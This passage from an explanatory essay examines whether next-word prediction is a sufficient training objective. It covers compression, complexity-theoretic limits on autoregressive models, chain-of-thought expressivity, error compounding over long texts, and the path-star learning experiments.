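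The record listed from September 2024 is 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte of the original file. That is below most estimates for English, but the two are hard to compare because the file contains formatting tags that compress easily and user IDs that don't. Mahoney adds that nobody had measured how well people predict this file, so the record can't be compared with human performance either.

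*Language Modeling Is Compression*, by Delétang and colleagues (2023), brought the equivalence back into discussion by showing that a language model trained mainly on text could compress images better than the PNG format, if the model's size was not counted. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that counting model size now makes the prize irrelevant to mainstream AI. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size, and the contest file is only one gigabyte. The essay also objects that predicting a fixed copy of an encyclopedia mostly tests local patterns in text. It proposes testing models on future edits to Wikipedia, because predicting which facts will go out of date requires some knowledge of how the world changes.

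### When predicting a text is harder than writing it

In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a public conversation, Sutskever names compression as one of two ideas that guided OpenAI from the beginning. He claims that good prediction takes understanding, and gives the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot full of clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the culprit's name, and to predict that name a model has to work out who did it.

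Suppose there are five suspects. A model that gives each the same probability has a log loss of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits on the culprit's name, and a model that has solved the case has a loss near zero. A model can also do better than chance without solving the case. It might learn that the obvious suspect in a detective novel is rarely guilty, and so give the right name a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then 1 bit, though it has learned only about the genre and not about this crime. To get close to the minimum loss, it would have to follow the clues.

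Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that predicting a text can require more ability than its writer had. His example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote the line "391, 17, 23" only had to choose 17 and 23 and multiply them. A predictor is given 391 first and has to find the factors. Nobody knows a practical way to do this when the primes are very large.

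This also shows a gap in Mahoney's reasoning. Mahoney says that people must implicitly know the probabilities of texts, because human speech and writing follow them. But people can produce texts in the right proportions without being able to calculate those proportions, just as someone can write the list without being able to factor large numbers.

Most of Yudkowsky's other examples involve no mathematics. Scientific papers report results that the researchers didn't know before the experiment, and predicting them would take more knowledge of nature than the researchers had. Making up nonsense words takes no skill, but predicting the next one would take detailed knowledge of the mind of the person making them up. A predictor also has to know which mistakes a given writer will make. Even if it imitates that writer convincingly, it wouldn't necessarily make the same mistakes itself.

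AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example. Doctors write up cases of a new disease that they don't understand, recording, for example, that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They can record this just by observing it, but predicting the fever from the earlier notes, in case after case, eventually requires a theory of the disease.

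However, even a perfect predictor only has to give the right probabilities based on the text so far. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes down the result, the best prediction is 0.5 for each side, and intelligence can't improve on it. If the doctors' notes leave out whatever determines who gets a fever, the best prediction is how often patients with such notes get one. How much ability the objective rewards therefore depends on how much the earlier text reveals about what comes later. Human guessing games can't show how much it reveals, because they measure only what people can find in the text.

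Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Several commenters on the post reject this comparison because being human is not a single task with a fixed standard, and people could do better at most things they attempt. One defends the narrower claim that the objective keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human ability. The examples support this claim well. It rules out the common argument that a model trained on human text can never be more capable than the people who wrote the text, but it doesn't show that any real model will surpass them.

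Sutskever makes a more ambitious claim in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggests that a good enough model could surpass people if asked what someone with great insight and wisdom would do, because it could work out from ordinary people how such a person would behave. A perfect model of human text wouldn't necessarily do this. When people continue a prompt about a brilliant person, they write what they imagine that person would say, and a model that predicts their text exactly reproduces their guesses. To surpass them, a model would have to generalise beyond the texts, and the log loss on those texts doesn't test for that.

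### What average loss can hide

The training loss counts every token equally, so an imperfect model can have a lower loss than another and still be much worse at predicting the tokens that require intelligence.

Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and depends on one of them, such as the choice of a number to substitute into an equation. Model A has an average loss of 2 bits on the other 999 tokens and gives the decisive token a probability of 0.01. Model B is slightly worse on those 999 ordinary tokens, averaging 2.01 bits, but gives the decisive token a probability of 0.9.

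| | Other 999 tokens | Decisive token | Average over the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,998 bits | 6.64 bits | 2.005 bits |
| Model B | 2,007.99 bits | 0.15 bits | 2.008 bits |

Model A has the lower loss, but when each model samples the decisive step, A produces the correct one 1% of the time and B 90% of the time.

The detective novel has the same problem on a larger scale. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens has a total loss of 300,000 bits. Solving the case saves at most 2.32 bits on the culprit's name, less than a thousandth of one percent of the total. The full saving is somewhat larger, because suspecting the right person also helps to predict earlier words, as in the gardener example. But a small improvement in predicting punctuation could easily reduce the loss by more.

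Cao and Vempala's theorem about small tests limits only a test's average advantage over all starting points, so it doesn't close this gap. If the test uses passages of 20 tokens, only 2% of the starting points in the proof put the decisive token inside the passage. Even if a model always got this token wrong, that error would add at most 0.02 to the test's advantage, well within a tolerance of 0.1.

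This objection doesn't affect a perfect model, because both A and B are above the minimum and further training could still improve either. It also seems plausible that once a model has learned the common patterns, more of the loss it can still remove comes from hard predictions such as these. But the average loss alone can't show how much of the remaining loss comes from reasoning and how much from style. Sutskever himself has stressed how far real models are from the ideal, saying in a later interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

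### Text without the things it describes

Another objection is that texts contain words but not the things the words refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen anything they describe. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

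Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn this relation. But the bear story also assumes that the octopus has learned from a limited set of messages that included nothing similar. A perfect model of all human text would assign the right probabilities to advice about bears and sticks. The story is therefore a stronger objection to learning from limited data than to using the perfect distribution as a target. One could still deny that the perfect model meant anything by its advice, but the advice would be as good as a person's.

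Mahoney answers the general worry with the example of a blind person who can say what colour the sky is because other people have said so. He thinks people can learn through words anything that a test in words could detect. Some knowledge, such as how to swim or recognise a face, does need experience, but he sees no way to test it in words alone. The Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page adds that novels are full of descriptions of three-dimensional scenes, from which a program could work out what words mean by how they relate to each other. But a blind person can still connect many other words with the world through touch and hearing, so the example shows only that words can make up for one missing sense, not that they can make up for all of them.

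Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen offer a mathematical reply in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022). One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their proof assumes that speakers are truthful and weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it. After "A poodle barked", the sentence "A dog barked" tells the listener nothing new, so speakers should add it as rarely as they say "A dog barked" twice in a row. If they do each of these once for every 1,000 times they stop after the first sentence, the equal ratios show that "A poodle barked" entails "A dog barked". If they follow "A dog barked" with "A poodle barked" 20 times for every 1,000 stops, the second sentence adds information, so "A dog barked" does not entail "A poodle barked".

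An exact model of such speakers' texts contains all these ratios, so someone who doesn't know what a dog is could use it to find out which sentences entail which. This refutes the view that word patterns carry no information about meaning, although it recovers only relations between sentences and not what "dog" refers to. Real writers don't behave as the proof assumes. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), by Merrill and colleagues, later tried a similar test on trained models. The test detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to how often people write things their readers could already infer.

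## Can every text distribution be computed one word at a time?

By the chain rule, any distribution over texts has correct next-word probabilities. But even if a process produces whole texts quickly, there may be no quick way to calculate those probabilities for an unfinished text. For some texts, as far as anyone knows, no computer could do so in a reasonable time.

### Primes first or product first

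In Yudkowsky's example of a web page of factored numbers, the order of the numbers affects how hard they are to predict. Suppose a writer picks two random two-digit primes, 41 and 97, and publishes them with their product, always listing the smaller prime before the larger. If the text reads "41, 97, 3977", a predictor can multiply the primes and give every digit of the product a probability of 1. If it reads "3977, 41, 97", the number after 3977 is just as certain, but a predictor that tries dividing by 11, 13, 17 and so on must test nine primes to find it.

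The writer does one multiplication in either case. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in schools takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Recovering the primes from their product by trial would mean searching through more than 10²⁹⁶ primes with 300 digits. There are faster methods, but no published one is fast enough for an ordinary computer to factor such a product.

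Cao and Vempala turn this into a theorem about texts of the form "The prime factors of m are p × q". They call a program efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n, such as n³. They assume that, for long enough numbers, no efficient program can factor more than 1% of the products of two random primes. An efficient program can generate these texts in exactly the right proportions by picking the primes first. But beyond some length, the total variation distance between the true distribution and the output of any efficient next-token predictor is at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, so the two distributions barely overlap.

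Gabriel Wu's 2023 blog post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* shows that a model could do little to get round this by mostly writing products that are easy to factor. If the model's average chance of factoring a random product is below ε, the overlap between its texts and the real ones is below √ε. For example, if the chance is below one in a million, the overlap is below one in a thousand.

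The writer remembers the primes while writing the product, but a next-word model has only the text so far. A Transformer can read the values it computed at earlier positions, but the text determines those values too, so they can't hold a secret choice of primes. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* that a generator without private memory can approximate one that has k bits of it if the first is roughly 2ᵏ times larger. For 20 bits that is a factor of about a million, and storing two 300-digit primes takes nearly 2,000 bits.

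The problem extends beyond prime numbers. A one-way function f is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Arnon and colleagues prove that for every such function, texts consisting of f(x) followed by x are easy to produce but infeasible to generate from left to right. Much of cryptography relies on one-way functions and would be insecure if every easily produced text were also easy to predict.

Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin tosses, show the effect on log loss. If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million binary digits, the seed is the only source of uncertainty, so a predictor with unlimited computing time would have an average total loss of at most 128 bits. An efficient predictor can barely do better than 1 bit per digit, or about a million bits in total. The entropy of a distribution can therefore be far below the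 lowest loss that a usable model can reach.

Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, views this behaviour more favourably. The uniform distribution treats every digit as a fair coin toss. The paper's main result, as explained in his blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity*, is that any efficient model that does at least as well as this distribution on pseudorandom strings is essentially the uniform distribution itself. When a process is too complex to calculate, treating it as chance is often the best a predictor can do, and it gives useful probabilities for much else.

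### A logic puzzle in a single symbol

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a limit that doesn't depend on factoring. They consider three properties that developers want from a text model. Efficient scoring means that the model can compute, in polynomial time, a score proportional to a finished text's probability. Efficient sampling means that it can quickly generate texts in the right proportions. Compact parameters means that the number of parameters grows at most polynomially with text length. Ordinary next-word models have all three, and Lin and colleagues show that this restricts which distributions they can represent.

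Their proof uses logical formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true. For example, "(B or C) and (not B or not C)" is true when exactly one of B and C is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the assignments that satisfy it are 10 and 01. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10⁹⁰ possible assignments. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula.

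Each text in their artificial language is a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A text of n symbols scores (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹, and any string with a wrong assignment scores 0. To score a string, a program only has to check the assignment and count the symbols. All the satisfying assignments of a formula have the same length, so they are equally probable given the formula.

From any formula F, we can build a longer one with an extra variable, A, at the front. The longer formula is true if every variable is 0, or if A is 1 and F is true. It always has the all-zero solution, plus one more for each solution of F. For the example with B and C, the solutions are 000, 110 and 101. The first symbol after the longer formula is the value of A, so it is 1 with probability 2/3.

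In general, if F has s solutions, this probability is s/(s + 1). It is 0 if F has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has any. A program that could estimate this single probability to within 0.2 could therefore decide whether any given formula is satisfiable. Lin and colleagues also rule out approximations to within any constant factor, even by programs that may use random numbers and sometimes fail.

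### Why more training would not help

The theorem assumes that NP ⊄ P/poly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and satisfiability is among the hardest of them. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time when given an advice string that depends only on the input's length and whose size is polynomial in that length.

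A trained network fits this description, with its parameters as the advice. The assumption is that no advice of this size would make every problem in NP easy. This is unproven, and it is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If it were false, a hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

The definition lets the advice come from any source, including any amount of data and training, or an oracle that supplied the best possible parameters. Training only chooses among parameter settings, and for long enough formulas no setting of a compact model gives the right probabilities. A larger model could handle longer formulas, but its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

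Most language models give every text a probability above zero. In the formula language, any such model with compact parameters and efficient predictions cannot even rank every possible text above every impossible one.

Specifying how a text should end creates a similar difficulty. A next-word model can easily condition on an opening, but conditioning on an ending requires summing the probabilities of all the passages that could lead to it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that calculating this sum exactly can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even when each next-word probability is quick to calculate. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related theorem, assuming only P ≠ NP. For some efficient next-word model and some easily checked rule, no efficient next-word model can produce all of the first model's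 texts that obey the rule, and no others.

### What other models give up

Lin and colleagues compare next-word models with model families that each lack one of the three properties. The last column of the table describes the sets of texts that a model can pick out by giving only those texts a probability above zero.

| Model family | Compact parameters | Efficient scoring | Efficient sampling | Sets of texts it can single out |
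|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, but not all, of those a program can recognise in polynomial time |
| Energy-based models | Yes | Yes | No | All of those, but none of the hardest sets in NP |
| Next-word models with hidden variables | Yes | No | Yes | Every set in NP |
| Lookup tables | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

An energy-based model can represent the formula language because it scores the formula and the assignment together. A lookup table can store the correct probabilities after every possible opening, but the number of openings grows exponentially with length. Hidden variables are closely related to how current systems reason.

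### How much the limit matters

Lin and colleagues' theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model would start to fail. It also concerns worst cases, so a predictor fails if it gets some formulas wrong, even if it handles nearly every formula that people write down. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily recognised sets of texts cause this problem or only specially constructed ones. The factoring example is stronger than a worst-case result, because cryptographers believe that random products of large primes are usually hard to factor.

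If a sufficient objective is one that could produce behaviour as intelligent as a person's, a model's failure to factor 600-digit numbers doesn't count against it, because people can't factor them in their heads either. But a person can write a text that gives such a number followed by its prime factors, by first choosing two primes and multiplying them on scrap paper. A model that must write the product first, with nowhere to keep notes, can't produce the same kind of text when the primes are large and random.

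*Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* gives more familiar examples. A Sudoku setter can start from a completed grid and erase numbers, and a crime writer decides who is guilty before planting the clues. The reader sees the puzzle before the solution and the clues before the culprit, so a next-word model has to produce them in that order.

How serious this is depends on how much the writer has hidden. If the culprit is one of eight suspects, the secret is 3 bits and Arnon and colleagues' factor of 2ᵏ is 8, so a predictor can consider each suspect in turn, as in the example of the gardener. A completed Sudoku grid contains about 72 bits, which is too many to try every grid, but solvers usually find the answer to a published puzzle by much faster methods. Prediction becomes infeasible only when the secret is large and no shortcut exists, and few ordinary texts seem to meet both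 conditions.

Most requests also need only one good answer, not the right distribution of answers. A model asked for a product followed by its prime factors could always write "3977, 41, 97", which would satisfy the user unless the primes had to be random. Gabriel Wu doesn't regard the limit as a barrier to human-level AI, because simple changes to how a model generates text, such as adding hidden tokens, would overcome it.

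The theorems weaken the argument from a perfect predictor, because for some distributions no usable program comes close to perfect prediction. Defenders of the objective therefore have to show that the predictors we can build are good enough.

### Written steps as extra computation

The limits above apply to any predictor that runs in polynomial time. A Transformer faces a tighter limit when it predicts a single token, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer uses the results of the one below. A longer text adds calculations that run in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number that can be done in sequence, each using the result of the last. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that this fixed depth limits what Transformers can compute. In the same year, Feng and colleagues showed that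 letting the model write intermediate steps allows it to solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a text describes how someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and then asks for their final order. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the rearrangements within its layers. If it instead writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, it only has to apply one rearrangement at a time, because the software feeds each written order back in as input and the layers can start from there.

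The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place Transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the complexity class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of components can solve. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, for which the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that a Transformer can solve such problems if it writes out a number of steps proportional to the input's length. This is a real gain only if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

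In the cups example, the gain might not show at realistic lengths, because a network could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten thousand rearrangements would take only 14 rounds, and large networks have dozens of layers. Predicting what a computer program will print is a better example of a task that needs many steps. Each step of the program can depend on the one before, and nobody knows a general way to get the result without running the steps in between.

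*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports Merrill and Sabharwal's later result that Transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. Such proofs typically show how a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The written tokens record the machine's state and memory contents, and the network computes each next step from them. With no limit on the number of steps, a Transformer can imitate any program. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) also credits Eran Malach with showing that intermediate steps extend what next-token predictors can do.

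*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) explains that, for an input of n tokens, a chain of thought of up to about log n tokens leaves a Transformer in the same complexity class, while a longer one can make it more powerful. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) treats the number of steps as a resource, like a computer's time or memory, and proves that even a small increase in its growth rate lets Transformers solve additional problems. A network can also add steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* cites a proof that such loops can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of steps.

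These theorems establish that suitable networks exist, but they don't show that training finds them. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that even language models with random, untrained parameters can carry out universal computation if software keeps feeding their output back in. The paper concludes that trained models fail because their prompts don't elicit the right computation, not because of any inherent computational limit. But a property that untrained networks share can't explain what training achieves. Universality also doesn't guarantee speed, so a universal computer may still take far too long to factor a large number.

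### Reasoning that the reader never sees

As far as anyone knows, factoring is hard even for a model that can write out a polynomial number of steps. But a chain of thought lets the model choose the primes first, as a human writer does. It can write "41, 97" in its notes, multiply them, and then give the reader "3977, 41, 97". If the software hides the notes, the reader sees only a text that would have been hard to produce without them.

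Call the hidden notes z. The same text could follow from many different notes, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

p(text) = Σ p(z) × p(text given z)

To sample a text, a program samples z, then samples the text that follows it, and removes z. Both sampling steps are ordinary next-word generation. To score an existing text, the program has to find every z that could have led to it and add up the probabilities.

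Suppose the model picks two of the 21 two-digit primes at random in its notes, with repeats allowed, and shows the reader only their product. There are 21 × 21 = 441 equally likely ordered pairs. The text "3977" comes only from 41 then 97 or 97 then 41, so its probability is 2/441. Finding those two pairs means factoring 3977. With 300-digit primes, generating the text would still be easy, but calculating its probability would be infeasible by any known method.

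This is the case of hidden variables in Lin and colleagues' comparison. In their logical example, a model could write an assignment in its notes and then show the reader only a formula that the assignment satisfies. Deciding whether a given formula has a probability above zero would then mean deciding whether it is satisfiable. Lin and colleagues also prove that hidden symbols at the end of a text add no power, so notes have to come before an answer to help produce it.

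The sum over z also makes training harder, because log loss requires the probability of the training text, which a model that relies on hidden notes can't easily calculate. The model could learn to predict the notes like any other words if they were part of the training text, but published text mostly leaves them out. A mathematician publishes the finished proof without the failed attempts, and a newspaper prints a puzzle without explaining how the setter made it. Worked solutions in textbooks and long discussions on forums are partial exceptions. A base model therefore sees many results and comparatively little of the reasoning behind them, and developers rely heavily on later training to teach models to write useful reasoning.

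## Does next-word training produce a predictor that holds up over long texts?

Bachmann and Nagarajan say critics often confuse two reasons a trained model may do badly on long texts. The model may predict each word well but occasionally make a mistake as it writes, and that mistake may spoil everything after it. Or training may never produce a good predictor, even for texts of exactly the kind the model learned from.

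### One wrong word in a hundred

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued in lectures against systems that write one token at a time because their errors compound. If a model picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step, the chance that n tokens in a row are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, that chance is about 13% for 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens.

The multiplication is correct, because it applies the chain rule to the event that every token so far is right. Whether the predictor holds up over long texts depends on which tokens count as wrong, how often the model picks one, and what happens afterwards.

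The formula counts any departure from a single correct response as an error, but most requests have many good answers. In the three-text language, even a perfect predictor writes "the cat sat" only 40% of the time, so a test that accepted only that text would fail it 60% of the time.

The formula also assumes a constant error rate. A model could average 0.01 by making no mistakes on nine problems out of ten and picking a wrong token 10% of the time on the tenth. It would get about 90% of 200-token answers completely right, instead of the 13% the formula gives. Some tokens are much easier than others. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small model the first step of a route and let it write the rest, its accuracy barely fell even on routes of 40 steps, because each remaining step took only a simple lookup.

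The last assumption is that the model can't correct a mistake. Suppose software divides the 200 tokens into ten blocks of 20, checks each one, and has the model rewrite any block in which it finds an error, until every block passes. A block is right with probability 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. If the checker never makes a mistake, the final text is always right, and the model writes about 244 tokens on average instead of 200. Even if the checker misses one faulty block in ten, the whole text is right 80% of the time. This only works where checking is reliable, which it often is for code but is harder to achieve for a biography or a legal opinion.

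### The cost of copying an expert

Researchers have studied the same problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert from recordings. A self-driving car trained this way may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The human driver never went there, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the car may drift further. Next-word training is a special case of imitation learning in which the human author is the expert, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action.

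In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how much a learner can lose by departing from the expert it imitates. Suppose the learner departs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visits. Over n steps, the chance that it departs at all is at most nε. If each step is worth up to one point, a departure can lose at most n points, so the expected loss is at most n²ε. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 points out of 100 for a task of 100 steps. For a task of 1,000 steps, it is all 1,000 points, so it no longer guarantees anything. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that the loss can grow this fast even in a world with only three possible situations.

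But Foster and colleagues also prove that training with log loss can avoid this growth. Because the log losses of the tokens add up to the loss on the whole text, training picks the model that gives the complete training texts the highest probability. Suppose it chooses among M candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and has N training texts. In the form given by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the result is that with 99% probability

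(Hellinger distance)² ≤ 2 ln(100M)/N

The Hellinger distance measures how far the model's distribution over whole texts is from the true one. If we score texts between 0 and 1 by any standard, such as coherence or the correctness of a proof, the model's average score is at most this distance below that of real texts. With a million candidate models and 100,000 training texts, the distance is at most 0.02. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the texts, so it is the same for a paragraph and a book.

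This is compatible with Cao and Vempala's bound, which grows with the length of the passage, because their bound takes the excess loss per token as given. In Foster and colleagues' setting, the model uses the same parameters to predict at every position, so a longer text provides more evidence about them and the upper bound on excess loss per token falls.

The result depends on shared parameters, which Transformers have, and on a fixed maximum score for a whole text. If every step can earn a point instead, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to the text's length, or with the square of the length if the expert, like a human writer, doesn't always act the same way in the same situation.

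The bound also depends on the number of candidates, and a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 20 billion training texts. Real networks usually learn from much less data than such worst-case bounds require. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner copied the expert as well on longer tasks as on shorter ones, or slightly better. Their small tests on language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

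### When no candidate is exactly right

The condition most likely to fail for human text is that one of the candidate models is exactly right. The limits on computation described earlier rule this out for some distributions. When no candidate is exactly right, errors can grow with text length, because minimizing log loss may not select the best candidate.

Suppose training has to choose between two imperfect models of 1,000-token texts. A "patchy" model is perfect on 999 texts out of 1,000 but has an excess loss of 5 nats per token on the other, which averages 5 nats per text. A "blurry" model is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.004 nats per token, or 4 nats per text. Training favours the blurry model because its log loss is lower. But 99.9% of the patchy model's texts are as good as real ones, while the blurry model's small deviations add up until a good test can usually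 distinguish its texts from real ones. With 10-token texts, the blurry model would still have the lower loss, but choosing it would hardly matter because its deviations would have little room to add up.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when every candidate assigns reasonable probabilities. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the true distribution, minimizing log loss may select one whose squared distance is about n times larger, up to the maximum. With ε² = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the selected candidate may be useless because its distance is near the maximum, even though the best candidate is nearly perfect.

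They also show that changing the loss for each token can't solve the problem, because any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has a worst case in which the squared distance is multiplied by a factor proportional to n. A method that compares candidates on whole texts keeps the factor constant, so the training texts contain enough information, but the method takes too much computation to be practical. For a simple family of next-token models, they prove that no fast method can stop the factor from growing with length, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

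This is a weakness of next-word training as an objective, not of writing one token at a time. The theorems describe worst cases, though, and don't measure how badly today's networks fit human text. If larger networks fit it more closely, the best candidate is closer to the true distribution and there is less error to multiply.

### Long tasks in practice

LeCun's formula can also be compared with what current systems do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that by 2026 the best AI agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

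Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during such a task. If it picked a wrong token 1% of the time and every wrong token were fatal, its chance of success would be less than 10⁻⁴³⁶. To succeed half the time, it could make a fatal error only about seven times in a million tokens. Either these agents pick wrong tokens far less than 1% of the time, or most of their errors do no lasting harm. Both are probably true. An agent can correct an error, for example, by running its code, reading the error message and trying again.

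Rare fatal errors could still limit the length of the tasks an agent can handle. If they occur at a constant rate per hour of work, an agent that completes half of all four-hour tasks will complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 77 minutes. The success rate could therefore fall exponentially with length, as in the formula, even though an error rate of 1% per token is much too high.

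METR's measurements come mostly from software tasks with a clear test of success, and the estimates for the longest tasks are unreliable because there are few of them. More importantly for the sufficiency argument, the agents had post-training and could use tools to check their work. Their success refutes the claim that autoregressive generation must break down over long texts, but it doesn't show how well a model trained only to predict text would do.

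### A route that is easy to find backwards

A model that checks its work still has to have learned something worth checking. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle, the path-star task, to show that teacher forcing can prevent this. Several separate paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the path that ends at a given goal. In a small version with two paths, the prompt lists the connections in random order:

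12→58, 7→4, 90→26, 7→31, 4→90, 31→12

It then gives 7 as the start and 58 as the goal. The answer is 7, 31, 12, 58. A person can find it by working backwards, since only 12 leads to 58, only 31 leads to 12, and only 7 leads to 31.

Teacher forcing allows a shortcut for most of the answer. To predict the 12, the model is given "7, 31" and only has to find the connection that starts with 31. It can predict the 58 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the step from 7 to 31, because 7 also leads to 4. To get this step right, the model has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything.

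Once a model has learned the shortcut, only that first step can teach it to trace the path back, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that one step is too little to learn from. If the model must combine five operations, each with ten candidates, there are 100,000 possible combinations. Getting four of the five right improves the prediction no more than getting none right, so gradient descent can't find the right combination by improving on partly correct ones.

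### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style Transformer, the larger pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. Each experiment used 200,000 examples with node labels drawn from 100 values, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly in most settings, but on new graphs they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, where the length of a path includes the start:

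| Graph | Random guess | Ordinary training | Answer written backwards | True prefix hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

To test for the shortcut, they gave the models a random first step and let them continue. The models followed that path to its end 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was the graph with 20 paths, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data.

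Writing the answer backwards removes the difficulty, because every step, including the first, is then a simple lookup. The networks succeed on this version, which shows that they can represent and learn the operations they need. In another version, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier part of the correct answer with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes near the goal first and worked back towards the start. The task became too hard for the networks trained from scratch, except for the small Transformer on the smallest graph.

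GPT-2 Large did no better than guessing when trained to predict only the first step, so the shortcut doesn't directly interfere with learning that step. Instead, it lets the model predict the other steps without learning to trace the path, which those steps might otherwise have taught it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no software added afterwards could get a plan out of such a model. That seems too strong for this puzzle. On a graph with five paths, a program that checked where each path ended and had the model generate another if the endpoint was wrong would need about five attempts. But if a task involved ten five-way choices and the program could check only the finished result, it would need nearly ten million attempts.

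### Changing the examples

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with two million examples and a smaller Transformer, and all 11 training runs failed. Every run succeeded when he kept the connections of each path together and in order, and placed the start and goal before the graph. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the random order of the connections. He also proved that a GPT-style Transformer can represent a solution to the original puzzle, so its failure must come from training.

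*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) presents several ways to train GPT-style models to search small graphs, most of which use ordinary teacher forcing. On the unmodified task, the models failed even with only nine nodes and a constant supply of new graphs, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the failure. They began to succeed when Frydenlund varied the path lengths, hid some of the earlier tokens, or trained them on branching trees.

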